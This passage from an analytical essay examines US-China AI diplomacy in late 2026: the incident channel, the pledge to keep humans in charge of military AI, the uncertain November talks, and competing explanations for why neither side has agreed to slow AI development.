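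Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides were discussing uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. But Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the White House document did not say who would run the channel or what kinds of incident would call for its use. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the document also gave no starting date and did not say what information the governments would share. Without those details, a government that kept quiet about an accident could claim it had broken no promise.

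Chinese commentators seem to have recognised the problem. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, set out what the next round might discuss. The governments would need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. Agreed consequences would make using the channel a real obligation. The post also called for more countries to have a voice in AI governance, but it did not propose a limit on the speed of development.

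On 8 October, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

### November 2026

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected an exchange of test methods, which belongs near the easy end of the table. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the governments were still establishing the incident channel more than six weeks after the summit. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

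Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

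The promise to keep humans in charge of military AI is broader than the one about nuclear weapons, but vaguer. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account repeated Xi's general call for human control of AI but, according to Centrum.cz, mentioned no specific limits on military systems. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Because the two governments have not defined the promise, neither can easily prove that the other has broken it.

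Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). That condition leaves room for alerts and tests but would probably exclude a serious slowdown, since much of AI companies' value rests on the expectation that their models will keep improving quickly.

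It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from about 21 November, said that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November and that their teams were settling the agenda and the participants. The date comes from that report alone. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round on 24 November as due that month. Abiri wanted the next talks to consider what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government nor any major news agency is known to have confirmed that officials met or that the talks produced any result.

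Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed agricultural trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that the Commerce Ministry announced the talks the following day. No similar announcement has confirmed the November round of AI talks. Until one does, that round counts as neither a success nor a failure, since the officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

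According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. They were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

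### Why there is no agreement on pace

So far the governments have agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, to talk about AI's risks and to create a channel for incidents. By Bessent's account, they have also agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. These commitments are easy to honour, at least as worded, and none limits how fast either country develops AI. The payoffs predict that such agreements would come first. But this is weak evidence that the payoffs are the cause, because governments would also start with something easy if they distrusted each other, faced opposition at home or had just begun to negotiate.

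At least one government might race even if it knew the other had stopped, or might prefer a race to any deal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The same confidence can explain both, since a government that expects to win loses little by talking but a lot by slowing down. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

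Distrust would produce the same lack of progress on pace, even if each government were willing to slow down once it was sure the other would. A government in that position should be eager for better ways of checking, while one that intends to race has little use for them. Joint research on verification would therefore help show which explanation is right, and Bucknall and colleagues' findings suggest that it would be fairly safe. If both governments paid for such research and built equipment that both trusted, but still refused to discuss pace, the payoffs would become a more likely explanation than distrust.

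The incident channel could also provide evidence. If either government reported an accident that the other could not have discovered, it would be revealing a weakness without needing to. Such a report would reduce distrust more than an alert about an attack already in the news.

Domestic politics is a third explanation, and direct evidence supports it for some of the delays. Disagreement within the US administration has slowed the accident memorandum. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* links the new American chip rules to the Republican defeat in the midterm elections and to the scandal over Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's reported affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Both strengthened calls for a harder line on China. Xi, by contrast, wants calm before a leadership congress in 2027. On 24 November, despite the chip rules, China extended its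 suspension of export limits on several critical minerals.

Politics can also make an easy subject easier to agree on. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is simpler to advance than AI or chip controls. A farm deal would also help Trump in agricultural states. If politics is the main obstacle to an agreement on AI, progress is likely to depend more on elections and changes of personnel than on new evidence about the danger. Agreements that require few concessions are also likely to stall when they offend an influential ministry or industry, even if both leaders support them.

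The simplest explanation is that the dialogue is new. A person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, and that the governments planned to take up specific issues in November. The farm talks show that two months can be enough to hold a working meeting, but AI officials, unlike farm officials, first have to agree on what "loss of control" means. If lack of time is the problem, the incident channel should have a definition, named contacts and reporting deadlines within a few months.

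Lack of time explains why the channel is unfinished much better than it explains why there is no deal on the pace of AI development. Neither Bessent's speech nor the Chinese list of topics included a slowdown, so even rapid progress on those topics would not lead to one. More time could still help indirectly if incidents or test results persuaded both governments that the risk was higher than they had thought.

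The dialogue also depends on trade relations, because the same officials run it within the trade talks. The two countries have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed and the incident channel collapsed with it, neither the payoffs from racing nor distrust about AI would explain the channel's collapse well, because the channel would be as useful to both sides as before. If the channel survived a trade dispute, that would suggest that both governments valued it for its own sake, but not that either was willing to slow down.
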